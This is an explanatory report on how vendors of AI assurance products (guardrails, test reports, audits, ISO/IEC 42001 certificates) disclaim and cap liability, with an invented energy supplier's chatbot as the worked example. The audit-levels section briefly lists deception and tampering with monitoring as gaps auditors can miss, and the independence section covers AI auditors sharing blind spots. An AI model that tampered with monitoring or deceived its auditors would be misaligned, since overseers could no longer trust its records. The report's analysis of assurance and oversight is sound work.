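# Liability and disclaimers in commercial AI assurance products

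## What AI assurance products are, and what it means to shift responsibility

AI assurance products are software, tests, audits and certificates that companies sell as evidence that an AI system is safe, secure or legally compliant. The market is young, and it grew as banks, utilities and public agencies gave customers access to chatbots and similar systems and found it hard to judge for themselves how those systems would behave. Below, the vendor is the company that sells the evidence, the buyer is the company that pays for it, and an outsider is anyone else who relies on it or suffers harm.

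Most vendors attach a disclaimer, a statement that they are not making a promise or accepting a responsibility that a reader might otherwise infer. A testing firm will typically write that its findings do not guarantee how the system will behave in use. The buyer therefore gets evidence of safety from a firm that does not accept responsibility if the system proves unsafe. Whether this evidence still changes anyone's legal position depends on the product and on the kind of change in question.

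### What vendors sell

A guardrail is software that screens an AI system's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever it classifies as harmful. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is a typical example. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six filters. The simplest blocks a list of banned words. Another looks for hate, violence or attempts to manipulate the model, and another compares a chatbot's answer with its source documents and flags statements they don't support. Buyers set the strength of the content filters, and AWS tells them to try different settings against their own requirements.

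A testing report records what happened when a specialist firm put questions to a system and scored the answers. *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), published by the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore body that promotes AI testing, describes one such job. AIDX tested Assure.ai, a customer-service chatbot that Fourtitude.ai developed for large enterprises and government agencies, and whose design includes a guardrail such as Amazon's. Fourtitude supplied 68 sample prompts on cultural, racial, religious and general safety topics. AIDX applied ten attack methods to each, producing 680 hostile test cases, and computed a score from the share of attacks that succeeded. The job took about three weeks. The pilot did not test accuracy, although Fourtitude had named it as a priority because a wrong answer could cost somebody money. Sellers of such tests range from start-ups to the big accountancy firms. The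 foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists 17 companies and the 16 testing firms that worked with them, including PwC, which tested an email generator for Standard Chartered's relationship managers.

Compliance platforms are software for keeping track of the AI systems a company runs, the legal requirements that apply to each, and the documents that show the company has met them. FairNow sells compliance tools like these, along with assessments such as a bias test for chatbots. The OECD lists that test in its public catalogue, with a warning that it does not measure a chatbot's safety or security.

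Audits are harder to define because people use the word for different things, so a buyer cannot infer much from the word alone. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, reserve "audit" for a check on a system's outcomes, usually after launch, and use "assurance" for a continuing examination that also covers how the system is built. Other writers call the broader exercise an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, counts a review by the non-profit evaluator METR among the first real audits. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, examining the company's methodology, test results and descriptions of safeguards. A growing industry of hired auditors, such as the consultancy ORCAA, serves ordinary businesses.

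A certificate gives the result of an assessment only as a pass. The British standards company BSI (2025) certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, and is accredited by the UK's national accreditation service. The certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI, so a certified company can still run a chatbot that works badly.

Some certificates now help companies get insurance. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents for customer support and other work, obtained a policy through the AIUC-1 certificate after 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that a single start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance.

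| Product | Who usually pays | Who receives the evidence | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | The company running the AI system | The same company | The company, and its users without knowing it |
| Testing report | The company that builds or runs the system | That company, often under a confidential contract | Its managers, and clients who buy the system from it |
| Compliance platform | The company with legal duties to meet | Its compliance staff | Its board, its auditors, regulators |
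| Audit | The company under audit | That company, which often decides what to publish | Customers, investors, regulators |
| Certificate | The certified company | Anyone to whom the company shows it | Corporate customers and their procurement teams |
| Certificate tied to insurance | The certified company | The insurer and the company's customers | The insurer in setting terms, customers in choosing a supplier |

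The company that gains from a good result nearly always pays for the assurance. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, warn that auditors who want to be hired again feel pressure to publish narrow and positive findings. They cite criticism of HireVue, which sells hiring software, for releasing selected findings from an already limited audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares the danger to the rubber-stamping in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. It discusses payment by insurers, regulators or an industry levy as alternatives, but recommends none of them, for lack of evidence about which would work.

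The people who rely on the evidence often see little of it. The public case study of Assure.ai contains only a disguised illustration of the results. Yet vendors market these products with outsiders in mind. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* recommends the certificate as a signal for boards, regulators and procurement teams, and BSI pitches venture capital investors on a separate letter confirming that a start-up's AI models have been tested.

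### A chatbot that gives the wrong answer

Brackwater, an invented home-energy supplier, wants a chatbot to answer its customers' questions. It pays one vendor $30,000 a year for a guardrail and a second vendor $20,000 for a test report. The second vendor asks the chatbot 400 questions and reports that 388 of the answers, or 97%, were acceptable. Both vendors disclaim any guarantee.

Two months after launch, the chatbot starts telling customers they can claim a $600 rebate on new heating controls. Brackwater's documents make clear that it ended that rebate long ago. The guardrail checks the answer against the documents but doesn't block it. None of the tester's 400 questions were about rebates. Before anyone at Brackwater notices, 1,400 customers have bought the controls, and the rebates they expect total $840,000.

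Brackwater will struggle to blame the software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable to a passenger after the airline's website chatbot misdescribed its bereavement fares. That leaves open whether the $50,000 Brackwater spent on assurance helps the company or its customers.

### The legal routes to compensation

Contract is the most direct route. A party that breaks a contractual promise owes the other side damages for the resulting loss, and if the promise was absolute, it owes them even if it was careful. The customers would argue that the rebate was part of their bargain with Brackwater. Brackwater would then look for a broken promise in its own contracts with the two vendors, but those contain the disclaimers and probably a liability cap, which limits what one party can owe. The customers signed nothing with either vendor, and a person generally cannot sue on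 someone else's contract.

A claimant can sue in negligence without having a contract with the defendant, but must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards that particular person), breached it, and so caused the loss. Common-law courts readily find such a duty when carelessness injures someone or damages property, but are much more reluctant when the loss is purely financial, as it is for Brackwater's customers.

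If a vendor's false statement of fact led the buyer to sign, the buyer may be able to undo the contract or recover damages for misrepresentation. For example, AWS advertises on its product page that one of its guardrail checks can "deliver provably truthful responses". If a buyer's chatbot gave a false response, a case for misrepresentation would depend partly on whether AWS's claim was a statement of fact or sales talk. A related claim, negligent misstatement, covers careless statements made outside a contract, if the speaker owed the listener a duty of care and the listener relied on the statement. It is the main way to recover financial loss in negligence, which courts are otherwise reluctant to allow. A lender or corporate client who had read the test report might bring such a claim. Brackwater's household customers never saw the report, so they cannot have relied on it.

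Product liability makes the producer of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, in many cases without proof of carelessness. Lawyers have long disputed whether software counts as a product. The EU has decided that it does, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. But these rules mainly cover injury and property damage, not losses like a missed rebate. They could apply if the chatbot had given bad advice about relighting a boiler and caused such harm.

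Consumer protection law lets regulators, and in many places consumers themselves, act against businesses that mislead the public. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, describes a 2015 case in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, pursued sellers of apps marketed as able to detect melanoma from phone pictures. A regulator could act against Brackwater for the chatbot's false offer, and against a vendor for overselling a guardrail. A disclaimer agreed between two companies would not bind the regulator.

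### Five meanings of "shifting responsibility"

In the plainest sense, assurance shifts responsibility when the vendor pays the buyer's loss. Brackwater honours the rebates and recovers some of the $840,000 from the guardrail vendor or the tester, either by proving a broken promise or by claiming under an indemnity (a promise to pay another party's losses from a stated kind of claim). Disclaimers and liability caps exist largely to prevent such recovery.

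They may instead mean that an outsider gains a second defendant. Here the customers sue the guardrail vendor or the tester directly. Brackwater remains just as responsible, and having a second defendant matters most if Brackwater has gone bankrupt. The customers' main obstacle is showing that the vendor or tester owed them a duty of care. The vendors' disclaimers are a less certain obstacle because the customers never agreed to them, but a court may treat a clear warning about who may rely on a report as a reason to find no duty.

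In a more modest sense, shifting responsibility means that the buyer gains evidence of having taken care. Brackwater shows the court its guardrail and its test report and argues that a careless company would have bought neither. *Frontier AI Auditing* makes this case for audits in general. It argues that, while the standard of care for advanced AI is unsettled, a company that followed a recognised and independent assessment practice can document its reasonable care in advance instead of having to argue for it after the harm. That is plausible, but the evidence helps only when the claim depends on whether the company took care, and Brackwater's diligence is irrelevant if its customers sue on a contractual promise.

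The evidence can also hurt the company. Farley and Lansang quote Cathy O'Neil, the founder of ORCAA, as saying that she most often loses work because lawyers fear that if she finds a problem the company cannot fix, it can no longer plead ignorance. A company that needed to defend its testing years later might also have only the report. AIDX, for example, undertook to delete its test data and results at the end of the Assure.ai project.

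The report may also fulfil a legal duty. Suppose Brackwater's licence requires an independent test before any chatbot goes live. The report then satisfies that condition, whatever the tester disclaims, and the regulator cannot fine Brackwater for skipping the test. New York City has a similar rule that bars employers from using hiring software without a recent independent bias audit. Meeting such a condition does not by itself defeat a claim for compensation, such as one from the 1,400 customers who are still $600 short.

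Finally, the burden of proof can shift, though this requires a statute. Suppose a statute provided that a company with a valid certificate is presumed to have taken reasonable care until the other side proves otherwise. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption. A judge can decide how much weight to give a test report, but must accept a presumption until someone disproves it. Brackwater's customers would then have to show what was wrong with the chatbot's design or supervision, and Brackwater holds the records they would need.

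One of these outcomes can occur without the others. A vendor loses money only if it pays Brackwater or loses a claim brought by a customer. The other outcomes are between Brackwater and the people it answers to, so a vendor's report can help Brackwater in court or before a regulator even if the vendor owes nothing to anyone. A disclaimer therefore does not settle whether responsibility has shifted, although it removes what most buyers probably thought they were paying for.

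### Why vendors disclaim, and what buyers say to that

Vendors have reason to be cautious, partly because failures are hard to predict. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) notes that an application connecting a model to a company's data and systems has more points of failure than the model alone, and that the tolerable level of error depends on the use. Safeguards can also fail. Salivio's *Testlio launches AI chatbot testing service amid scrutiny* (2026) reports early data from the testing firm Testlio in which nearly half of the high-severity issues came from guardrails and fallback handling. Vendors also do not control what customers do after testing, so Brackwater can weaken a filter or swap the underlying model the day after the tester leaves. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* accordingly states that customers are responsible for the content they generate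 with the service.

If Brackwater's tester keeps a fifth of its $20,000 fee as profit, it earns $4,000 on the job, and paying the $840,000 would take the profit from 210 such jobs. A chatbot repeats its mistake to everyone who asks, and a fault in a popular guardrail could affect many buyers in the same week. Insurance reduces some of this risk, but *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a study of liability as a signal of competence, notes that general liability policies began to carry exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

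There is also no accepted standard for what a competent tester does, so a court would have to work one out after the harm. Accreditation is only beginning. Singapore introduced a scheme for AI testing firms on 14 October 2026, as AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported, and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes it as the first of its kind in Asia. The Future Society, a policy non-profit, told NTIA that making auditors absolutely liable would wrongly assume that they can audit for novel risks. It favoured sharing liability among developers, deployers and auditors.

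Buyers reply that evidence nobody stands behind is worth little, and a decent economic argument supports them. *Insuring the Fallback* begins by observing that a fluent report no longer proves much about its author, now that a machine can write one. A promise to pay damages is more informative, because a competent firm expects to pay less often. If a careful tester misses a serious fault in 2 jobs out of 100 and a sloppy one in 20 out of 100, a promise of $100,000 per miss costs the careful firm $2,000 a job on average and the sloppy firm $20,000, which is its entire fee. Only the careful firm can afford to make the promise. A disclaimer costs both firms nothing, so it doesn't help the buyer tell them apart. The paper acknowledges that the argument fails when the promise is larger than the buyer could ever collect. A small testing firm cannot credibly offer Brackwater $840,000 unless an insurer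 backs it.

The Future Society also warned NTIA of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. NTIA asked whether auditors should answer to the public as well as to their clients, and left the question to courts and legislatures. The White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy had gone further on software in general, calling for legislation to stop publishers with market power from fully disclaiming liability by contract.

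The buyers' complaint seems too strong for a report like the one on Assure.ai, if the reader gets the full version. A competent engineer can look at the 68 prompts and ten attack methods, notice that they don't cover accuracy, and rerun the tests. The tester's willingness to pay for mistakes matters less when others can check its work, but it matters a great deal for a bare certificate or a one-line score, where the reader has little to rely on except the tester's confidence.

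## Working out what the evidence covers

An assurance report supports a claim about one system, examined in a particular way during a particular period. Brackwater still faces the rebate claims even if its tester was right about every answer it scored. A buyer therefore needs to know what the evidence covers before asking who pays if it is wrong.

A reader should look for eight things, in this order: the system and version, the criteria, the period, the examiner's access, the level of assurance, the exclusions, the intended readers, and whatever ends the report's validity. Accountants have long written reports with these parts, so one of theirs is a useful example. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) covers a cloud-hosting company in Manchester. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on a service company's security controls, which are the routines and technical measures that protect its customers'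 data.

### System, criteria and period

ANS's auditor examined what the company calls its Managed Service Solution System, which the report describes at length. A chatbot needs an even more exact description because small changes alter how it behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but someone enables a new tool, relaxes a filter or changes the documents it draws on, and the old findings no longer apply to the system customers are using. A buyer should therefore expect the report to list the model version, standing instructions, guardrail settings, documents and tools. If Brackwater's report names only "the customer assistant", nobody can establish later whether the tester examined the version that offered the rebate.

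Criteria are the benchmarks the examiner applies. A SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and ANS chose security alone. It also wrote the list of controls for the auditor to test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety policy, from adequacy reviews, which check whether the policy is good enough. A company with a weak policy can still pass a compliance review. In a test report the criterion is usually a scoring rule, and Brackwater should ask what "acceptable" meant, because an answer could be polite and relevant but wrong about the rebate.

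The two types of SOC 2 report differ in the period they cover. Type 1 covers the design of the controls on a single date. Type 2 covers a longer period, which Wolf & Company's *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* puts at 6 to 18 months, and includes tests of whether the controls worked. ANS's report is a Type 2 for the year to 31 July 2024. The auditor dated it 4 November, when the newest evidence was 96 days old. That gap is tolerable for a hosting company's routines, but a chatbot may have changed several times in 96 days. Most AI test reports are closer to Type 1, since the tester works for a few days or weeks on one configuration.

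### Access and the level of assurance

A tester who can only send questions and read the replies learns less than one who can also read logs, switch off the guardrail and interview staff. Testers take the company's word for what they cannot check. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international accountancy standard for assurance on matters other than past financial accounts, requires the practitioner to ask the company to confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. If the evidence is still insufficient, the practitioner must qualify the conclusion, refuse to give one, or withdraw. Accountants call the refusal "disclaiming a conclusion". It means that the evidence supports no view either way, and it is different from the disclaimers in a vendor's contract.

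The standard has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner works until the risk of a wrong conclusion is acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, for example that the controls met the criteria. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material error. The IAASB attaches no percentage to either level.

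A limited-assurance conclusion uses the same wording, "nothing came to our attention", whether the assurer spent two days reading policy documents or a month testing. The standard therefore requires the report to summarise the work and to state that the assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance would have been. Buyers need to read that summary to learn what work supports the conclusion.

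ANS's auditor worked to the American equivalent of the higher level, which still leaves room for failure at two stages. The auditor is only reasonably sure that the controls were adequate, and even adequate controls give only reasonable assurance that ANS met its security commitments. The opinion is favourable, but some tests found "exceptions", where a control did not work as described. The report ends with management's response to these exceptions, and the auditor did not check that response. The tests fill more than a hundred pages, and a buyer with a specific worry should start there.

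Many AI testing products offer neither reasonable nor limited assurance. The IAASB's definition of assurance excludes consulting, and it also excludes a list of attacks and results with no overall conclusion against stated criteria. Such a list can be more informative than a limited-assurance opinion, but the buyer cannot assume that the tester followed the accountants' rules on independence, quality control or records. For example, practitioners under the standard may not discard their working papers before a retention period ends.

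### Exclusions, readers and expiry

ANS runs part of its service on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its auditor did not evaluate Microsoft's controls or the controls that ANS expects its customers to operate, and the auditor's opinion holds only if both sets of controls worked. A similar report from a chatbot supplier could leave out the company that provides the language model, which is the component most likely to produce a wrong answer. The buyer would then need separate evidence about the model.

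The auditor also restricts who may use the report. Permitted users include ANS, its customers and prospective customers, business partners and regulators, provided they understand the system and the limits of its controls. ANS has put the report on its website, but anyone outside that group who relies on it does so against the auditor's written instruction. The restriction comes with this type of report. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) describes a related accountants' report, on a whole organisation's cybersecurity programme, that is suitable for general use. Sometimes outsiders get no report at all. In the "minimalist" version of a compliance review that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company publicly discloses only that a review took place.

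A SOC 2 report has no expiry date, but ANS's auditor warns that controls "may become inadequate because of changes in conditions". Under the IAASB's standard, a practitioner who learns of facts that would have changed the report must respond, but has no duty to keep checking after the report's date. No one monitors the controls after that date unless the buyer has arranged it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings should lapse when their assumptions fail. Each certification would name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how the company deploys the system, and would define in advance which changes are material. After a material change, the certification would lapse until an auditor had reviewed it again. A company's governance might need a deep review once or twice a year, each new release would trigger its own review, and software would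 monitor the system's behaviour continuously.

The principle seems right, but the trigger is hard to define. As the proposal acknowledges, nobody has agreed how large a change in an AI system's abilities should force a new review, and behaviour can shift gradually without an obvious event. A strict trigger could require Brackwater to retest every fortnight, while a loose one would leave outdated certificates in force. The rule would also help vendors, who could answer a complaint by saying that their finding had already lapsed. Brackwater can adopt a version of the rule without the tester's cooperation by recording the tested configuration and treating the report as expired when any part of that configuration changes. It would still depend on its model supplier to announce updates.

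### Why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not cover a model

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is poor evidence about a chatbot because the certifier did not examine the chatbot. The final draft of the rules for firms that issue these certificates (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines an AI management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives for AI and the processes for achieving them. An auditor would ask whether Brackwater assesses risks, assigns responsibilities and follows up incidents.

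Certifiers say openly that management-system certificates do not cover products. Bureau Veritas tells clients with certificates for management systems other than AI, such as information security, that the mark "covers your management system, not your products". NQA forbids its clients to display its marks in any way that suggests a product conforms to a standard. BSI says that ISO/IEC 42001 "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation". Product certification is separate and uses another standard, although the management certificate can count towards it.

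The scope line on the certificate deserves more attention than the logo. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* notes that the certified "organisation" can be a single department, so a supplier may hold a valid certificate that doesn't cover the team behind its product. According to SQS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, the certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

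Good management probably leads to better systems. Kim and colleagues treat that link as a widely accepted premise and do not try to prove it. A company that reviews its chatbot's documents every month will likely notice an outdated offer sooner than one that doesn't. But nobody can calculate a failure rate from the certificate. The certifier's responsibility is correspondingly narrow. ISO/IEC's draft requires certifiers to carry insurance or something equivalent, but explains that the liability "is not product liability" and concerns breaches of organisational duties under the standard.

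### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the leading developers, modeled partly on accountants' two levels of assurance. The AI levels measure how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, so a developer could receive a very high-assurance finding that its safeguards are bad.

| Level | Time and access | Estimated cost | What the auditor can still miss |
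|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to the system and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; internal documents, sample logs and interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud |
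| 3, high | Several years; all models, processes and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks had never encountered |

The important step for a buyer is from level 1 to level 2. At level 1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, repeats some of the company's own tests, and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 were not feasible when the proposal appeared in January 2026.

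The cost figures are loose estimates, and several contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and would benefit from a larger market. Still, Brackwater's test cost a fifteenth of the lowest estimate for level 1. A chatbot for household customers needs far less scrutiny than a frontier developer, but at that price the tester probably accepted most of the company's statements without checking them.

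### Grading the auditor's independence

Professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no question about money and relationships. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, argue that this is too crude for audits of AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision, and for audits partly done by AI. They instead give an audit three grades, each from 0 to 3.

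- **Control of the auditor.** Self-review gets 0, a second team in the same organisation gets 1, and an outside firm that the audited company pays gets 2. A 3 requires a third party, such as an insurer or a notified body (an organisation that an EU state designates to check products), to appoint and pay the auditor and to secure enforceable access.
- **Shared components.** An auditor that uses the same model, guardrails and tools as the audited system gets 0. A different model family, vendor and set of tools earns 2. A 3 means that the two share no component that learned from data, as when the auditor uses fixed rules that anyone can rerun. If either side withholds the details, the grade cannot exceed 1.
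- **Integrity of the evidence.** The system's own account of what it did gets 0, and logs that its provider controls get 1. Signed logs with an outside witness get 2 because later changes would show. Records from protected hardware, which would also expose entries that someone fabricated at the start, get 3.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. For example, a regulator's auditor who uses the audited company's own model to check the system's reports gets 3, 0 and 0, so the overall grade is 0.

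Shared components are the least familiar of these concerns, but they can increase the share of faults that a system and its auditor both miss. If each misses 10% of faults and the misses are independent, both miss 1%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, both miss p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is the 10% miss rate. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges, from seven model families, that was equivalent to only about two independent opinions. The effective number of opinions from n judges is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which gives a correlation of about 0.44 for this panel. At that correlation, the system and its auditor would both miss nearly 5% of faults instead of 1%. The judges were scoring text, not auditing systems, so the comparison is only indicative.

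The model gives a worse result for a company whose internal audit team checks an agent with a second agent from the same model family. If 90% of misses are shared, the second agent catches about a tenth of the faults the first agent missed. If the team then reports 60% of what it catches, 5.9% of the faults the first agent missed are reported. Both inputs are assumptions, so the 5.9% figure illustrates the danger but does not measure it.

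Taking the lowest grade is deliberately pessimistic, and the paper concedes that a 2 for control need not equal a 2 for evidence. The grades are probably more useful as questions to ask a vendor than as a way of ranking vendors. Brackwater's tester would get 2 for control, but if it won't disclose which model marked the 400 answers, its overall grade is at most 1.

A high grade doesn't make a system safe. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that a badly designed audit with a high grade produces only "well-attested irrelevance". They also want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. In one set of web records they discuss, 74 readings stopped at exactly the instrument's limit of about 8 megabytes. A signature on such a record would be valid but would cover only the part the instrument had read.

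### What the scores can support

Once the scope is clear, the buyer can examine the numbers. Suppose a guardrail catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and that 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. The guardrail blocks 950 of the harmful requests and lets 50 through. It also blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless requests, or 9,990. About 9% of its 10,940 blocks are therefore correct.

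The figure is low because harmful requests are rare. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, about 49% of blocks would be correct. In a vendor's test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the figure would be 99%. A buyer should therefore ask for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately and apply them to its own traffic. A company may also weaken the filter when customers complain about false alarms, and the measured 95% catch rate would then no longer apply. If the vendor promised only a 95% catch rate, the 50 harmful requests that got through do not show that it broke its promise.

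A system with a perfect test score can still fail in use. Suppose a tester runs 300 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The result therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but a 1% rate is still possible and would mean about 10,000 failures in a million conversations. The upper limit after a perfect score is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so a buyer who wants to exclude a rate above one in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tests without a failure.

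AIDX's 680 test cases for Assure.ai may not be independent, because they were variants of only 68 prompts. If all ten variants of a prompt tended to succeed or fail together, the evidence would be closer to 68 tests than to 680. A perfect score would then rule out only failure rates above roughly 4%, instead of 0.4%.

Brackwater's tester found 12 failures in 400 questions. Allowing only for sampling error, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 5%, and that range applies only to questions like those in the sample. The rebate error was outside the sample, so another 4,000 questions about tariffs and meter readings would have narrowed the range without finding it. Brackwater could have improved its chances of finding the error by drawing questions from its customer-service records, since customers were presumably already asking about rebates.

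## Reading the vendor's disclaimers and liability caps

Once a buyer knows what its evidence covers, it can check the contract to see what the vendor would owe if that evidence were wrong. The amount is usually small because several terms combine to limit it.

Delve, which sells software that helps companies prepare for security and privacy audits, publishes its standard contract, the Services License Agreement (revision 9.25). The contract is fairly short and contains nearly every common term. Delve rejected public allegations about its business in 2026, but its contract's wording is ordinary. The readings below assume that a court would enforce the terms as written, which isn't certain, and that the buyer has negotiated no changes.

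Suppose Brackwater pays Delve $12,000 a year. Delve's software reports that Brackwater has closed the accounts of all its former employees. Some are still open, and a thief uses one to copy customer records. Brackwater loses $400,000.

### Delve's promise and the remedy for breaking it

Section 5.1 contains Delve's warranty, a promise about the quality of a product or service. Delve promises reasonable efforts, in line with industry standards, to keep its software running with few errors and interruptions. Because the promise concerns effort, a failure does not by itself break it. Brackwater would have to show that Delve did less than a reasonable company in its trade would have done. Delve could also argue that it promised to keep the software available, not to get every status report right. Brackwater would answer that a wrong report about open accounts is the sort of error Delve promised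 to minimise.

Two conditions in section 5.2 make the warranty easy to lose. Brackwater must install every free update and report the fault in writing during the "Warranty Period", a term the contract never defines. Courts often read an unclear term against the company that drafted it, but Brackwater would have to litigate to find out whether a court would do so here.

A customer who proves a breach of section 5.1 gets no damages. Under section 5.3, Delve can repair or replace the software. If the software as a whole does not work substantially as its documentation describes, Delve can instead end the contract and refund the prepaid fees for the unused period. Delve chooses the remedy and also writes the documentation. If Brackwater had paid for a year and Delve ended the contract after nine months, the refund would be $3,000.

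### The general disclaimer and the compliance disclaimer

Under American sales law, a merchant usually makes an implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, which lawyers call merchantability. A seller who knows the buyer is relying on its judgement may also make an implied promise that the goods suit the buyer's particular purpose. Courts disagree about whether these rules apply to online software. In section 5.5, Delve avoids this question by disclaiming both promises and any others not expressly in the contract. It also declines to promise that its services will succeed "in resolving any problem".

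In section 5.6, Brackwater agrees that Delve supplies only recommendations and does not guarantee full compliance with any law or standard, including SOC 2, and that Brackwater alone must make sure it complies. The section also covers conversations, emails and messages, so if a Delve employee wrote to Brackwater that it was ready for its audit, Delve could treat the email as one more recommendation. This disclaimer probably matters more to a buyer than section 5.5 does, because few buyers think about merchantability and most are paying in the hope of passing an audit.

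### An indemnity for intellectual property only

Under Section 6, Delve covers only claims that its software infringes someone's copyright, trademark or US patent, not claims about a data breach or a failed audit. If customers sued Brackwater over the stolen records, a broad indemnity would oblige Delve to pay for the defence and any damages, but Section 6 would not.

In return, Brackwater must indemnify Delve if the data Brackwater uploads infringes a third party's rights or breaks privacy law. Brackwater also agrees not to upload personal information, apart from login details, without a separate written agreement. A buyer could easily break that term by accident, since the evidence for a security audit often includes staff lists and training records.

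### Excluded losses and the cap

Two exclusions narrow any claim for damages, and a cap then limits what remains. Section 7.1 excludes indirect and consequential losses, which are roughly those that arise from the buyer's particular circumstances rather than naturally from the breach. Section 7.2 excludes lost profits, lost business, lost revenue and the cost of a substitute service, even where a court would call those losses direct. As an exception, Delve can claim lost profits from a buyer that breaks the licence terms, for example by copying the software.

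Suppose Brackwater's $400,000 loss consists of $250,000 in lost revenue from a departing corporate client, $30,000 for replacement software, $70,000 for investigators and $50,000 in payments to customers. Section 7.2 excludes the first two items, leaving $120,000. Delve would argue that some of the remainder is indirect and that section 7.1 excludes it too. Section 7.3 then caps whatever is left at the fees Brackwater paid in the twelve months before its claim. That is $12,000, or 3% of the loss, so Brackwater bears at least $388,000. To cover the whole loss, Delve would have to raise the cap to about 33 times the annual fee and drop the exclusions.

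Brackwater might well recover less than 3%. Section 5.3 provides the only remedy for breaking the promise in section 5.1, so Brackwater needs another legal ground to claim damages at all. If it pays monthly and claims after three months, the cap is $3,000. Because the cap is based on the twelve months before the claim, a buyer that stopped paying more than a year before it claimed would face a cap of zero.

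A gap in the drafting may help Brackwater. The exclusions expressly cover tort claims, which include negligence claims, but the cap refers only to damages "under this agreement". A lawyer could argue that a negligence claim falls outside the cap.

Delve accepts somewhat more liability for leaks of confidential information. A compliance vendor holds detailed records of its customers' security weaknesses, and if Delve leaked them, the buyer could claim indirect losses that section 7.1 would otherwise exclude. The twelve-month cap would still apply.

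Few companies would sue for $12,000. The contract makes the loser of a lawsuit pay the winner's reasonable legal fees, which helps a buyer with a strong case and deters one with a doubtful case.

### Promises outside the contract

Delve's contract ends with an entire-agreement clause, under which the signed document replaces sales proposals and all other statements, spoken or written. The clause also excludes any extra terms in the buyer's order. If a salesperson had promised that Brackwater would pass its audit, that promise would not be part of the contract. Brackwater could not add it through its purchase order, because any amendment needs both parties' signatures.

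AWS (2026) has a similar term in its customer agreement. AWS advertised "mathematically rigorous guarantees" for one guardrail check in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). A buyer suing for breach of contract would have to find such a guarantee in the agreement, where AWS provides its services "as is" and disclaims all warranties.

### How other vendors' terms compare

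Contracts for other kinds of assurance product follow much the same pattern. Guardrails AI's *Terms of Use* (2025) covers guardrail software. Mindgard's *Master Services Agreement* (2026) covers security testing, in which Mindgard attacks a customer's AI system to find weaknesses. AWS's customer agreement covers Bedrock Guardrails along with the rest of its cloud services. Accounting firms set their terms in engagement letters with individual clients. Those letters are generally private, so a buyer has to ask for one to make the same comparison.

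| Vendor | Promise about performance | Cap on what the vendor owes | Main excluded losses | Limits on sharing | When the buyer must indemnify the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delve, compliance software | Reasonable efforts to minimise errors and interruptions | Fees paid in the 12 months before the claim | Indirect losses; lost profits and revenue; substitute services | Buyer may share the software and manuals only with its own customers | Its data infringes others' rights or breaks privacy law |
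| Guardrails AI, guardrail | None | Fees for the 12 months before the event; no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Indirect losses, including lost profits and business interruption, with the same exception | Internal use of outputs only | Claims from its use of the outputs, or from its breach of certain terms |
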